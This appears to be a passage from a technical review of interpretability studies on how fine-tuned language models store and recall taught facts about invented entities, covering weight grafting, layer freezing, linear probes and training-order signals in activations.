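Each of the three datasets has just under 10,000 templated training texts. The main dataset pairs invented films with real actors. The second pairs invented films with invented actors. The third shuffles the casts of real films, so fine-tuning may have to overwrite facts the model had already learned.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters. The test prompts are close to the training text. One is the headline about Molly Hagan. The other asks who starred in a movie alongside her, followed by "An actor named", and has almost the same wording as one of the training templates. Neither prompt mentions the film, so they test a link between two people.

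An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient score because several continuations are reasonable. For example, after "starred in a movie with", a model might continue with "the", and it might split "Robert" into tokens in more than one way.

### What each position contributes

These are the results for the headline prompt and the main dataset.

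| Where the fine-tuned weights run | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Near zero |
| At the first actor's name only | Partial, 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| At the last token only | Partial, 53% in Gemma |
| At the name and the last token | Full or nearly full in all four models |
| Everywhere except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |
| Everywhere | 100% in Gemma |

Swapping in the fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token is enough for the model to retrieve the fact, which it can't do if both tokens are left out. Nief and colleagues conclude that there are two pathways and that either can sometimes be enough by itself. The 28% and the 53% are their examples of strong single pathways.

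The evidence for enrichment alone is weaker than that summary suggests. Nief and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned weights at every token except the last, so those weights processed the full name. Accuracy was still near zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia, which almost always needed fine-tuned weights at the last token to produce the taught fact. Only GPT-2 XL did much better.

This could mean that the representation of the name didn't contain the fact, or that it did and the original weights at the last token failed to extract it. Grafting combines weights that were not trained together, and Nief and colleagues noticed that a grafted model sometimes falls back on very common words. In one case, with only the name grafted, Gemma gave "a" a probability of 37%, "an" 15%, "the" 9% and the correct "Robert" 1.6%. The fact had some influence on the output, but the model would not have given it as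 its answer.

That example counts as a success under the top-5 score, but "Robert" is also a name the model might guess. When GPT-2 XL ran fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the name and the last token, it kept predicting the same few first names, including John, Michael and Robert. Guesses can't account for much of the overall result, because accuracy in that condition was near zero, but they make individual low-probability successes hard to interpret. With stricter scores, such as requiring the right token to come first, the pattern was the same but each pathway alone was weaker.

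In the main experiments, the models went through the data ten times at a fairly high learning rate and began to forget other things. When Nief and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth of that learning rate and 10,000 additional texts from the web and film reviews, the results were similar, but accuracy was lower with the fine-tuned weights at only the name or only the last token. A single pathway may therefore be sufficient mainly after intensive fine-tuning.

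The last token was just as important in the question prompt, which ends in "named", as in the headline prompt, which ends in "with". "With" is a preposition that belongs to the relation, but "named" has no particular connection with co-stars, which suggests that the last token matters because of its position and not the word itself.

The tokens between the name and the last token seem to play a part in some models. In every model but Gemma, using fine-tuned weights at every token except the name worked better than using them only at the last token, and the gap was large in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens before the last one can also extract information and pass it along, but did not investigate this.

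### Differences between the models

| Model | Layers | Last token alone | Everything except the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 18 | Strong (53%) | Near zero |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Strong | Near zero |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | Weak | Near zero |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Weak | Much better than the others |

Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which strengthens the recall pathway, and that GPT-2 XL's many layers may help it enrich names. Both ideas are plausible, but four models are too few to test them. Gemma and Llama are newer than GPT-2 XL and Pythia, but they also have fewer layers, a different activation function and a different method of normalising vectors, any of which could explain the difference in results.

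All four models are also very small by 2026 standards, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may work differently. If the two newer models are the better guide, current models would probably also show strong recall at the last token, but a trend from two old models to two slightly newer ones is weak evidence.

### Which parts of the model do the recalling

Attention in each layer uses four kinds of weight matrix. The query, key and value matrices determine which tokens the model attends to and what it takes from them. The output matrix turns the result into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The recall pathway could depend on any of these matrices or on the feedforward network.

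To find out which fine-tuned weights held the new facts, Nief and colleagues needed a model that had learned everything about the task except the answers, and they used the reversal curse to get one. They trained a *task model* on sentences in which, for example, Tom Cruise always comes before Josh Hartnett. This model learned the names and the phrasing, but it can't complete "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with". They also trained a *relation model* on both orders, which can complete that sentence.

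They then grafted selected parts of the relation model into the task model, at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, grafting attention's output matrix and the feedforward networks worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the feedforward networks. Without the output matrix, accuracy dropped by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Grafting these parts in just the last quarter of the layers (four of 16 in Llama) restored most of the performance.

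So the parts that determine which tokens the model attends to had learned the task, and needed little or no further training to handle a particular pair of actors. The pairing itself was stored in the output matrices and late feedforward networks.

Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention damaged extraction more than disabling the feedforward networks did, but this need not conflict with Nief and colleagues' result. Disabling attention at the last token prevents information about the name from reaching it, so later layers can't determine whose co-star to output. Nief and colleagues left attention on and changed only how the model processed attention's output.

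Agarwal's timings for pretrained facts are consistent with this. At the last token, information about the relation began to control the output 10–16 tested layers before information about the entity did, a gap of 31–44% of the model's depth. The order was the same in all four models. If taught facts follow the same schedule, information about the co-star relation is already present at the last token when information about Molly Hagan arrives, and the late feedforward networks are well placed to combine the two.

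Nief and colleagues conclude that the recall pathway also needs fine-tuning to adapt attention at the name to the task, even if the name doesn't carry the answer. They started from the original pretrained model and swapped in the task model's attention at the name and at the last token. At the last token, they also swapped in the relation model's output matrices and feedforward networks in the upper half of the layers. This hybrid recovered much of the fine-tuned performance.

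"Needs" may be too strong, since Gemma reached 53% in the earlier experiment with the original weights at the name. The task model also learned about the same two actors in the other order, so its attention at "Josh Hartnett" might retain some information about Tom Cruise.

### Do invented actors behave like real ones?

The results were similar for real actors in invented films, invented actors in invented films, and real films with shuffled casts. This surprised Nief and colleagues, who infer that fine-tuning can freely change relations for both known and unknown entities, at least within a narrow context. They add that earlier research on model editing found such changes don't carry over to other contexts.

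For taught entities, the dataset with invented actors matters most, because only its prompts open with a name the model first saw in fine-tuning. The results there show that a model doesn't need a familiar name to use either pathway. But grafting only measures *where* in the prompt the fine-tuned weights have to run, so it could give identical results for two names even if the model recalls a whole career for one and a single co-star for the other.

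The contrast between known and unknown names is also weaker than it sounds. The real actors came from a list of people with Wikipedia pages, many of whom are not especially famous, and a model with one or two billion parameters may know little about someone like Molly Hagan. The invented names came from a program that generates ordinary-looking ones, such as Antonio Hubbard and Charles Carpenter. These are much easier for a model to handle than random strings such as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' "sjdhf". A sharper test would compare world-famous actors with random strings.

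Nief and colleagues also tried prompts that include the invented film's title, and found that swapping in fine-tuned weights at the title alone was not enough to recover the co-star. Swapping them in at both the title and the last token helped in all four models. Using them at the title as well as the first actor's name helped GPT-2 XL, made almost no difference in Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse. Because the models learned of the films only through fine-tuning, this is some evidence against strong enrichment at a newly learned name. But a simpler explanation is that the first actor appears in every training template and the title only in some, so training would have linked the co-star more strongly to the actor.

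### Real films from after the model's release

Templates imitate human writing poorly, so Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five machine-written rewordings of each article.

The main pattern held with natural text. Using fine-tuned weights at only the name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else did no better than the original model. Each pathway by itself was weaker than with the templates, so much weaker that Nief and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it was among the 50 most likely tokens. The two pathways seem to depend on each other more with natural text.

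This is a small check on a single model. Gemma's pretraining text may have included some information about the films from before their release. Articles also mention people in different orders and in different kinds of sentence, which affects what a model can recall from them.

### If the last token is enough

Gemma produced more than half of the taught co-stars when the original weights processed the names. A fine-tuned model can therefore answer correctly about an entity without enriching the representation of its name.

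Grafting the last token shows that recall there *can* supply the answer. It doesn't show that Gemma adds nothing to the name's representation when all its fine-tuned weights are running. Both pathways operate in the intact model, and grafting the name as well as the last token raised Gemma from 53% to nearly its full accuracy. The fine-tuned weights therefore do something useful at the name, though part of their contribution may be adapted attention that helps recall rather than the fact itself.

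GPT-2 XL gives the clearest sign of real enrichment. For 28% of its prompts, the original weights, which had never learned the fact, retrieved it from a name that the fine-tuned weights had processed. This is stronger evidence than finding the fact with a probe, because the model's own extraction mechanism used the information. However, the prompts all concern co-stars, so the name's representation might encode a loose association with Patrick Dempsey rather than the fact that he and Molly Hagan made a film together. Prompts about another relation would help to distinguish these explanations. If a grafted model also continued "Molly Hagan was born in" with "Patrick", the loose association would be the better explanation.

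Hochman and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that when the relation comes after the entity in a prompt, models can also enrich and extract pretrained facts at the relation's tokens and at the last token. In those cases, deeper attention and feedforward layers hold the link between entity, relation and answer. Nief and colleagues found something similar for taught facts, so it may be fairly normal for a taught entity to depend partly on late recall.

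It is much harder to establish whether taught facts depend on late recall *more* than pretrained ones do. Weight grafting needs a version of the model from before it learned the fact. Fine-tuning provides one automatically, but a finished model that learned Abraham Lincoln's birthplace in pretraining has no counterpart that lacks only that fact. A checkpoint from early in pretraining could be used instead, though it would differ from the finished model in many other ways.

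The balance between the pathways affects what a model can do with a fact. If the model retrieves the fact at the name, the fact is available to every later token and to many layers. If the model retrieves it in the last quarter of its layers, in response to wording much like that of the training text, it can still give the fact as the answer but has few layers left to use it for anything else. Nief and colleagues tested only questions that need a single fact, where this makes no difference.

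## Which layers store a taught fact, and what the model can infer from it

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what models can infer from newly taught facts and which layers make those inferences possible.

After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The fine-tuning text never mentions Japanese, so the model has to combine the taught fact with something it learned about Tokyo in pretraining. This is *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from a fact that was in the training data but isn't in the prompt.

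### Two kinds of inference

Feng and colleagues paired 20 invented people, with ordinary names such as Grace Miller and Owen Foster, with 20 real cities. They built two datasets:

| Dataset | Taught fact | Inference tested | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop | John Doe lives in Tokyo | People in John Doe's city speak Japanese | The language of Tokyo |
| Second-hop | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is John Doe | The location of the temple |

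Both inferences are two-hop questions. Tokyo is the *bridge entity*, meaning that it is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. The datasets differ in which hop is new. Only the first-hop dataset contains questions about a taught entity. In the second-hop dataset, the new fact is about Tokyo, which the model learned about in pretraining, and the invented name is just the answer.

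The score is the rank of the right answer among all the answers in the dataset, counting from zero. A perfect model scores 0, and guessing scores about 9.5. The test is lenient because the model only has to rank "Japanese" above the other languages in the dataset.

The main experiments used OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers. After eight passes through the taught facts, its mean rank was 0.00 on both those facts and the first-hop inferences, and 1.80 on the second-hop inferences.

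### Informative, upstream and downstream components

Feng and colleagues explain these inferences with three groups of components. A component here is an attention head or an MLP at one layer and one token position.

*Informative components* store the taught fact in weights that fine-tuning changed. In the example, they turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo". *Upstream components* process the prompt and give the informative components the right input, such as a representation of John Doe. *Downstream components* turn the result into the answer, here "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning doesn't need to change the upstream or downstream components. Feng and colleagues call this arrangement an *extractive structure*.

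Each role has a score, written in the following notation. *R* is the log-probability that the original model gives to the first token of the right answer. A component *C* with weights W computes an output y = f(z, W) from an input z. A prime (′) marks values from the fine-tuned model, and an arrow means "replace with".

The informative score measures how much the answer improves when *C* alone gets its fine-tuned weights:

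I = R[W ← W′] − R

For the downstream score, *C* keeps its original weights but receives the input that it would get if fine-tuning had changed all the earlier layers. If the answer improves, *C* can make use of the new information:

D = R[y ← f(z′, W)] − R

The upstream score starts from the importance of *C*, which is how far *R* falls when the component's average output, y*, replaces its actual output. An upstream component should matter more once the later layers contain the taught fact. The score is therefore its importance with fine-tuned later layers minus its importance with the original ones:

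U = (R[late ← late′] − R[late ← late′, y ← y*]) − (R − R[y ← y*])

Running all these replacements would take a long time, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, which show how *R* responds to very small changes. The upstream score needed a further approximation.

### Where the scores fall in OLMo-7b

In the first-hop dataset, the informative scores are concentrated in the early and middle MLPs at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream scores in late MLPs and attention heads at the last token. OLMo-7b therefore seems to retrieve "Tokyo" while it processes "John Doe" and to convert it into "Japanese" at the end of the prompt. This is the enrichment pathway, which closely resembles what earlier studies found for pretrained entities.

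In the second-hop dataset, upstream scores are high in the early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name, where the model works out which city the landmark is in. Informative scores are high in the late MLPs at the last token, where the model looks up that city's mayor.

Both tokens of a name store information, whereas earlier work on pretrained facts emphasised the last token. The dataset may partly explain this difference. All 20 people have different first names, so "Grace" is enough to identify Grace Miller, and the model doesn't have to combine the two tokens. In Allen-Zhu and Li's population, many people shared each first name, so the model would have had to combine them.

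Late attention heads at the last token also store part of the taught fact, in both datasets. Earlier studies mostly treated attention as a way of moving facts between tokens. Using a quite different method, weight swapping, Nief and colleagues also found taught facts in attention's output matrices at the last token.

### Freezing layers during fine-tuning

To test the scores, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7b again with some layers frozen at their pretrained weights. The table shows mean ranks, where lower is better.

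| Frozen layers | First-hop fact | First-hop inference | Second-hop fact | Second-hop inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Freezing the first 24 layers made the model fail most of the first-hop inferences, and freezing the last eight made it fail most of the second-hop ones. The model still learned the taught facts perfectly whenever at least some layers could change.

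The order of the steps explains the pattern. To get from John Doe to Japanese, the model must retrieve "Tokyo" before the late layers that convert cities into languages. If only the last eight layers can learn that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model retrieves the city too late for that conversion. In the second-hop questions, the model first has to get from the temple to Tokyo, so the link from Tokyo to its mayor must be stored in later layers. Freezing the first 24 layers even improved these inferences, from 1.80 to 0.50, presumably because it forced the model to store the fact in those later layers.

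This is further evidence that a correct answer doesn't show that the model stores a fact at the entity's name. The frozen first 24 layers process "John Doe" exactly as they did before the model learned anything about him. So subject enrichment in the early and middle layers can't include Tokyo, yet the model still ranks Tokyo first when asked where he lives.

Freezing limits which layers are trained but not which tokens they act on, so the last eight layers could in principle have added the fact at the name. They more likely added it at the last token, given where the scores fall and that Nief and colleagues' models could often retrieve facts with fine-tuned weights at that token alone.

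Freezing layers during training shows where a model can store a fact. To find where ordinary fine-tuning stores it, Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then reset some of them. Resetting the first 24 worsened the rank of the first-hop facts from 0.00 to 5.10 and that of the inferences from 0.00 to 8.40. Resetting the last eight left both at 0.00. So most of what the model needed to recall facts about invented people was stored in the early and middle layers, which is good evidence for enrichment of taught entities in this model. Resetting either group did little damage to direct recall of the second-hop facts (ranks of 0.95 and 0.10), which suggests that the model had stored them redundantly.

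### Other evidence on storage and use

Feng and colleagues' "early" group covers three-quarters of the model. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) had earlier divided the model more finely in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They used two kinds of text to teach models the capitals of invented countries and the animals those cities were famous for. One kind stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other linked the two names only indirectly, for example by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then giving the colour of Andoria's capital.

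Llama 3 8B answered all the simple questions correctly whether it was trained on plain statements or indirect text. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.2% after training on plain statements and 98.8% after training on indirect text. The model trained on plain statements also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned that the words occur together, which is enough to answer a simple question.

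Zhang and colleagues then reset the fine-tuned weights progressively, starting from either end of the model. After training on plain statements, simple recall depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' because the middle layers and the lowest third both fall largely within their first 24 layers, but a fact stored in those layers may not always be usable for more than simple recall.

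The comparison isn't exact. Feng and colleagues also trained on plain statements, and their model made the first-hop inferences perfectly. But ranking 20 options is an easier test, and a link between words might be enough to bring up "Tokyo" for the later layers to use.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. They then asked questions that combined two taught facts, which is harder than combining a taught fact with an old one. When a model failed, they copied the vector at the entity's name from one layer into another layer of the same model and let the model continue from there.

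For Qwen2.5 1.5B on biomedical facts, copying a vector from one layer to another raised accuracy from 7.8% to 44.0%. Copying a vector from an unrelated fact raised it only to 15.0%. The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and helped when copied into the middle layers. Copying worked best at the entity's name and less well at the end of the prompt. In many failed cases, the information was therefore already at the name, but not in the layers where the model could use it. The 44.0% is an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers that worked best.

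Dai and colleagues also turned this into a training method. During fine-tuning, they pulled the name's vector at the model's middle layer towards its vector three-quarters of the way through the model. Accuracy on the combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen2.5 models and rose by about 20% in two Llama 3.2 models, and recall of the individual facts was unaffected. The entities were real genes, drugs and academic papers or authors, some of which the models may have known, so this isn't a clean test of new names. Still, it means that finding a taught fact at the name is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also matters which layer the fact is in.

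### How a model learns to use facts it hasn't met yet

Fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" does not train a model to infer the language spoken in his city, so something else must have prepared it to make that inference. Feng and colleagues propose that this preparation happens in pretraining, when a model encounters a consequence of a fact it has already learned.

Suppose a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorise the new sentence separately, or it can learn to retrieve "Tokyo" from its own weights and convert it into "Japanese". Learning to retrieve and convert also works for people the model learns about later. On this account, if the sentence about Japanese comes first in training, the model can only memorise it, because there is no stored fact to retrieve yet.

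To test this, the researchers needed an inference that no model could have learned in pretraining. They assigned a random animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both kinds of statement about 80 invented people, with either all the dax statements first, all the wug statements first, or the two mixed. They then taught each model dax statements about 20 new people and tested it on the corresponding wug statements, which it had never seen.

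The model learned about the original 80 people equally well in all three orders. But the model that had seen the wug statements first was much worse at inferring the new people's animals. It had read the same sentences as the others, the same number of times, so the difference came from what it already knew when it read them. It still improved a little, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another, unknown mechanism must contribute.

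The second test moved the learned skill from one model to another. The researchers took a model that had learned the dax statements and trained it further on the wug statements. The resulting change in weights should contain the procedure for turning a person's city into an animal. They added this change to a second model, which had learned dax statements that assigned different cities to the same people:

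W(graft) = W(new facts) + [W(old facts, then old implications) − W(old facts)]

If the change contained only memorised pairs of people and animals, the second model should output the old animals. If it contained a procedure, the model should output animals that match the new cities.

| Model | Rank of animals matching the new cities | Rank of the old animals |
|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 |
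| With the weight change | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Control | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The weight change improved the rank of the matching animals from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the researchers trained the original model directly on the wug statements, without any dax statements, and transferred that change instead. It carried over little besides the old animals. The main transfer also raised the old animals somewhat (3.30), so the model had partly memorised the answers as well as learning the procedure.

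### Dependence on pretrained machinery

The model therefore handles a taught entity with mechanisms it learned for other entities. Fine-tuning links John Doe to Tokyo, and everything the model infers about the language comes from what it had already learned about Tokyo. The inference can succeed even if the model's representation of John Doe contains little besides a city.

This also predicts that a model may be able to use a new fact for little beyond answering direct questions if pretraining rarely required it to retrieve facts of that kind and build on them. More text about the entity might not help, because the model would lack a general ability to use that kind of fact.

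The mechanism is also sensitive to the learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, OLMo-7b learned the facts and their implications. At about three times that rate, it learned the facts just as completely but was much worse at the implications. Two models with the same score on direct recall can therefore differ greatly in what they infer, because of a setting that most users of a fine-tuned model never see.

Feng and colleagues found the same broad effects in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, though weaker and more dependent on the training settings. In the weight-transfer experiment, the best average rank over five runs was 1.5 in OLMo-7b, 3.7 in Llama, 4.6 in Qwen and 5.2 in Gemma. OLMo-7b may be unusually good at this, so the figures from the main experiments are closer to a best case than a typical one.

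A model can also apply the procedure where it shouldn't. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave five models facts about invented people and, for a fifth of those people, a second fact that always went with the first. Some pairings were sensible, such as a city and its language, and others were arbitrary, such as a country and a programming language. They then tested the models on the second fact for the remaining people.

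The right language had a mean rank between 0.00 and 0.13 among ten options. The arbitrary programming language had a mean rank between 0.15 and 3.63, so most of the models also extended a meaningless pattern to new people. As few as four examples of each pairing could be enough. When the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, the mean rank ranged from 0.19 in Gemma 2 9B to 4.55 in Qwen 2 7B, where the model did no better than guessing. Prior knowledge seems to make true patterns easier to learn, but it doesn't reliably block false ones.

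Huang and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a model with one attention layer. Training tended to produce solutions in which people who share the first fact also share an internal route to the second, whether or not the two facts are really connected. So when a model makes a plausible inference about a taught entity, that is evidence that it has linked the name to something, but the same process could also fill in false attributes that nobody taught.

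### Linear readability and generalisation

Whether a model can use a fact it already knows to learn something new may depend on how it represents that fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes *active* facts, which a model can use in this way for a given task, from *inert* facts, which it can only recall.

The researchers made new relations by relabelling old ones. For example, they might relabel the continents as animals, with the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on statements that Paris's emblem is the crab and Tokyo's is the zebra, without mentioning continents. The statements were set in a fictional novel so that they wouldn't contradict what the model had already learned. If the model then outputs the crab as Munich's emblem, it must have used something it had already learned about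 Munich and Paris.

Before this fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the activations at the last token of the name. They trained the probe on some places, tested it on others, and subtracted from its score the score for always guessing the most common answer. They also measured how often the unmodified model recalled the original answer.

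They did this for 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the correlation between linear readability and accuracy on the held-out names was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they accounted for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in a large pretraining corpus. In the one model where they tested it, replacing animals with thirteen other categories of label made almost no difference.

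Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to 0.40 to 0.58 once the researchers accounted for linear readability. So a model may know two relations about equally well and still be much better at drawing inferences from one of them.

The errors also suggest that fine-tuning uses some of the same structure as the probe. When a fine-tuned model wrongly assigned Munich the zebra, Mehri and Schütze translated the error back into "Asia" and checked whether the probe would have suggested it. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, against 8.8% when they shuffled the errors among the names. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, against 7.3% when shuffled. Most errors matched neither set of answers.

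Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model start from the same activations and both have to sort new names into groups after seeing examples of each group. It is more informative that fine-tuning all of a model's weights so often fails where a simple linear classifier fails, since fine-tuning could in principle have found another way to use the facts that the model can recall.

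The study didn't change how the models represented anything, so it can't establish cause. Yang and Park (2026) come closer, on a much smaller scale, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task using cities from the same region, and tested it on combinations of cities from different regions.

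In these experiments, the models' internal representations determined what fine-tuning could achieve. The models finished pretraining with nearly the same error, but their accuracy on the mixed combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the set-up, adding each city's true coordinates to the activations raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates had no effect. Training two poor models to copy a good one's internal representations raised their accuracy to 27–28%, but training them to copy its outputs left them at about 7%.

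Yang and Park also trained models in which no pretraining statement connected the Americas with the rest of the world. These models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing connections didn't join them, and none of 25 runs then generalised across the two regions. Fine-tuning may likewise fail to connect a taught entity with the entities a model already knows. But a new name may be easier to place than these thousands of cities, because it has no established position in the model.

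### The same test on taught entities

Mehri and Schütze used only real places, people and organisations that the model had learned about in pretraining. Their correlation therefore doesn't show how taught entities behave, though their method would be well suited to studying them.

A researcher could teach a model where several hundred invented people live, in a handful of countries, and confirm that it recalls every answer. A linear probe on the model's activations at each name would measure how well the person's country can be decoded. The researcher would then give the model emblems for some of these people, determined by country, without stating the rule, and test whether it can infer the emblems of the rest. The comparison group would be real people from the same countries whose places of residence the model recalls equally well.

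If the invented people generalised as well as the real ones, their taught facts would be active in the same sense as pretrained facts. If they did worse despite perfect recall, the facts would be at least partly inert. In that case, low readability by the probe would suggest that the model's representation of the name doesn't contain the facts in a usable form. High readability would be more surprising, and would mean that the link between readability and generalisation found in pretrained entities doesn't carry over. The researcher would also have to check that the second round of fine-tuning hadn't damaged the first set of facts.

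A more direct test would freeze every layer except the last eight, so that the model could learn the people's countries only there. Feng and colleagues' results predict that it would recall the countries perfectly but generalise poorly.

Some existing evidence points towards a positive result. Allen-Zhu and Li found that how readable a fact was from a person's name closely tracked accuracy on questions about invented people, although their models learned those people in pretraining. The dax and wug experiment comes even closer, because the model learned a new relation on top of cities it had only just learned for invented people. The model succeeded when the dax statements came first, which shows that taught facts can be active. Nobody measured how readable those cities were from the names, so we don't know whether linear readability was the reason.

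## Whether a taught entity's name looks familiar inside the model

Fine-tuning may make a name familiar to a model even if the taught fact is hard to read from the model's activations at that name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They found that a fine-tuned model's activations show whether it was trained on a name and roughly how recently.

### Famous people behind random aliases

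The questions about the 16,000 famous people cover attributes such as birth date, region and occupation, with coarse answers such as "1st century BC" or "Europe". A random three-token alias replaces each real name, so Cleopatra might appear only as "xyzab". A second version of the data has more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and much more varied wording.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided the people into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group at a time, making five passes through each. By the end, the model had trained equally on all six groups, but its training on the first group had ended five stages earlier.

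They then gave the model a kind of question that was not in the training data, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded its activations before it answered. All the aliases have the same number of tokens, so they could compare activations at the same position across thousands of questions.

They averaged the activations for each group at one layer and token position, which gave six averages, c1 to c6. To compare the groups, they took the difference between the first and last averages, and averaged it over two training runs and four test questions:

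axis = average of (c1 − c6)

The researchers also trained linear probes to tell any two groups apart. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases in its two groups and tested it on the other 20%. The held-out aliases were still part of the language model's own training data.

### Six averages in training order

Along this axis, the six averages fell in the order of training, in roughly a straight line. The way the researchers built the axis guarantees that the first and last groups are far apart, but not that the middle four fall in order between them. The order also held in two training runs that they had not used to build the axis.

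The four runs used different aliases and test questions, yet their lines were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, since fine-tuning on unrelated strings would otherwise have produced a different direction each time. This is plausible, but the runs all started from the same weights and used similar data, which could also explain why the directions were similar.

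The probes distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, or about 80% with the natural aliases. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The signal was strongest in the last eight of the model's 16 layers, at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question. It was absent at the alias's first tokens, which aren't enough to identify the alias.

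The signal is small, and a plane through the six averages captures only about 1% of the variation in the activations. It appeared across models and training methods, including three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA fine-tuning, where probes reached about 85%. Repetition wasn't necessary, since one pass through 20 different examples per person worked as well as five passes through four. The probes did no better than chance when the researchers mixed all the groups from the start or used a model without fine-tuning, so the signal doesn't come from the aliases themselves.

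The model can also learn to output this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model in two stages, then trained it to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra training. The later layers can therefore use the signal, though this doesn't show that they do when the model answers ordinary questions.

### From never seen to seen recently

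The most important result for taught entities comes from copies of the model that the researchers saved after each stage, when it had not yet trained on some of the groups. Those groups were at one end of the axis, the most recent group was at the other, and the groups trained on earlier were in between.

This axis doesn't always separate aliases the model has seen from ones it hasn't. From the fourth stage onwards, the first group was again among the never-seen groups on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore built another axis from the difference between a never-seen group and the first group. This second axis separated seen from never-seen aliases in every saved copy of the model. It also put the groups in training order, though they hadn't chosen it for that.

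So fine-tuning moves a taught name away from untaught names built the same way. The familiarity test also requires the taught name to move towards the names of entities the model learned in pretraining, but the experiment didn't include any of those.

The mark seems to belong mainly to the name rather than to particular sentences about it. In one variation, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified the stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this weak signal disappeared after further training on mixed data.

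### What the axis tracks

The axis could reflect when the model first saw an alias, when it last saw the alias, or how much it has trained on the alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained some models further to distinguish between these possibilities.

In one test, a seventh stage repeated one of the six groups. That group's average moved to the "most recent" end, so the axis doesn't track when the model first encountered each group. Sometimes later groups moved with it, and their order reversed.

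In another, they trained one stage for 15 passes instead of five, which moved its average further towards the recent end, so the amount of training also matters.

The most puzzling result came from 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together. By then the model had seen every group equally recently, and nothing in the training rewarded it for distinguishing them. The averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order. Probe accuracy on the first and last groups fell from over 90% to about 63%, or from about 80% to 60% with natural aliases. Most of the decline came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed nearly flat.

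Recency alone can't explain this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered the average time of all exposures as an explanation, but doubted that too. They suggested that the distinction may have persisted through training because it was harmless.

Forgetting is another possible cause. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged recall of earlier ones. If something similar happened here, the axis might partly measure how much the model still remembers about each alias. That would fit the effects of repetition and extra passes, and the sharp drop once mixed training showed the model every group again. Forgetting would not easily explain why the original order persisted through 30 passes.

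### Ruling out simpler explanations

The probes might also be detecting a simpler difference, such as larger activations or greater confidence for recent aliases. Activations at the last token were about 4.5% larger for recent aliases. But at another position, where the average size was the same for both groups, the probes still reached about 70%.

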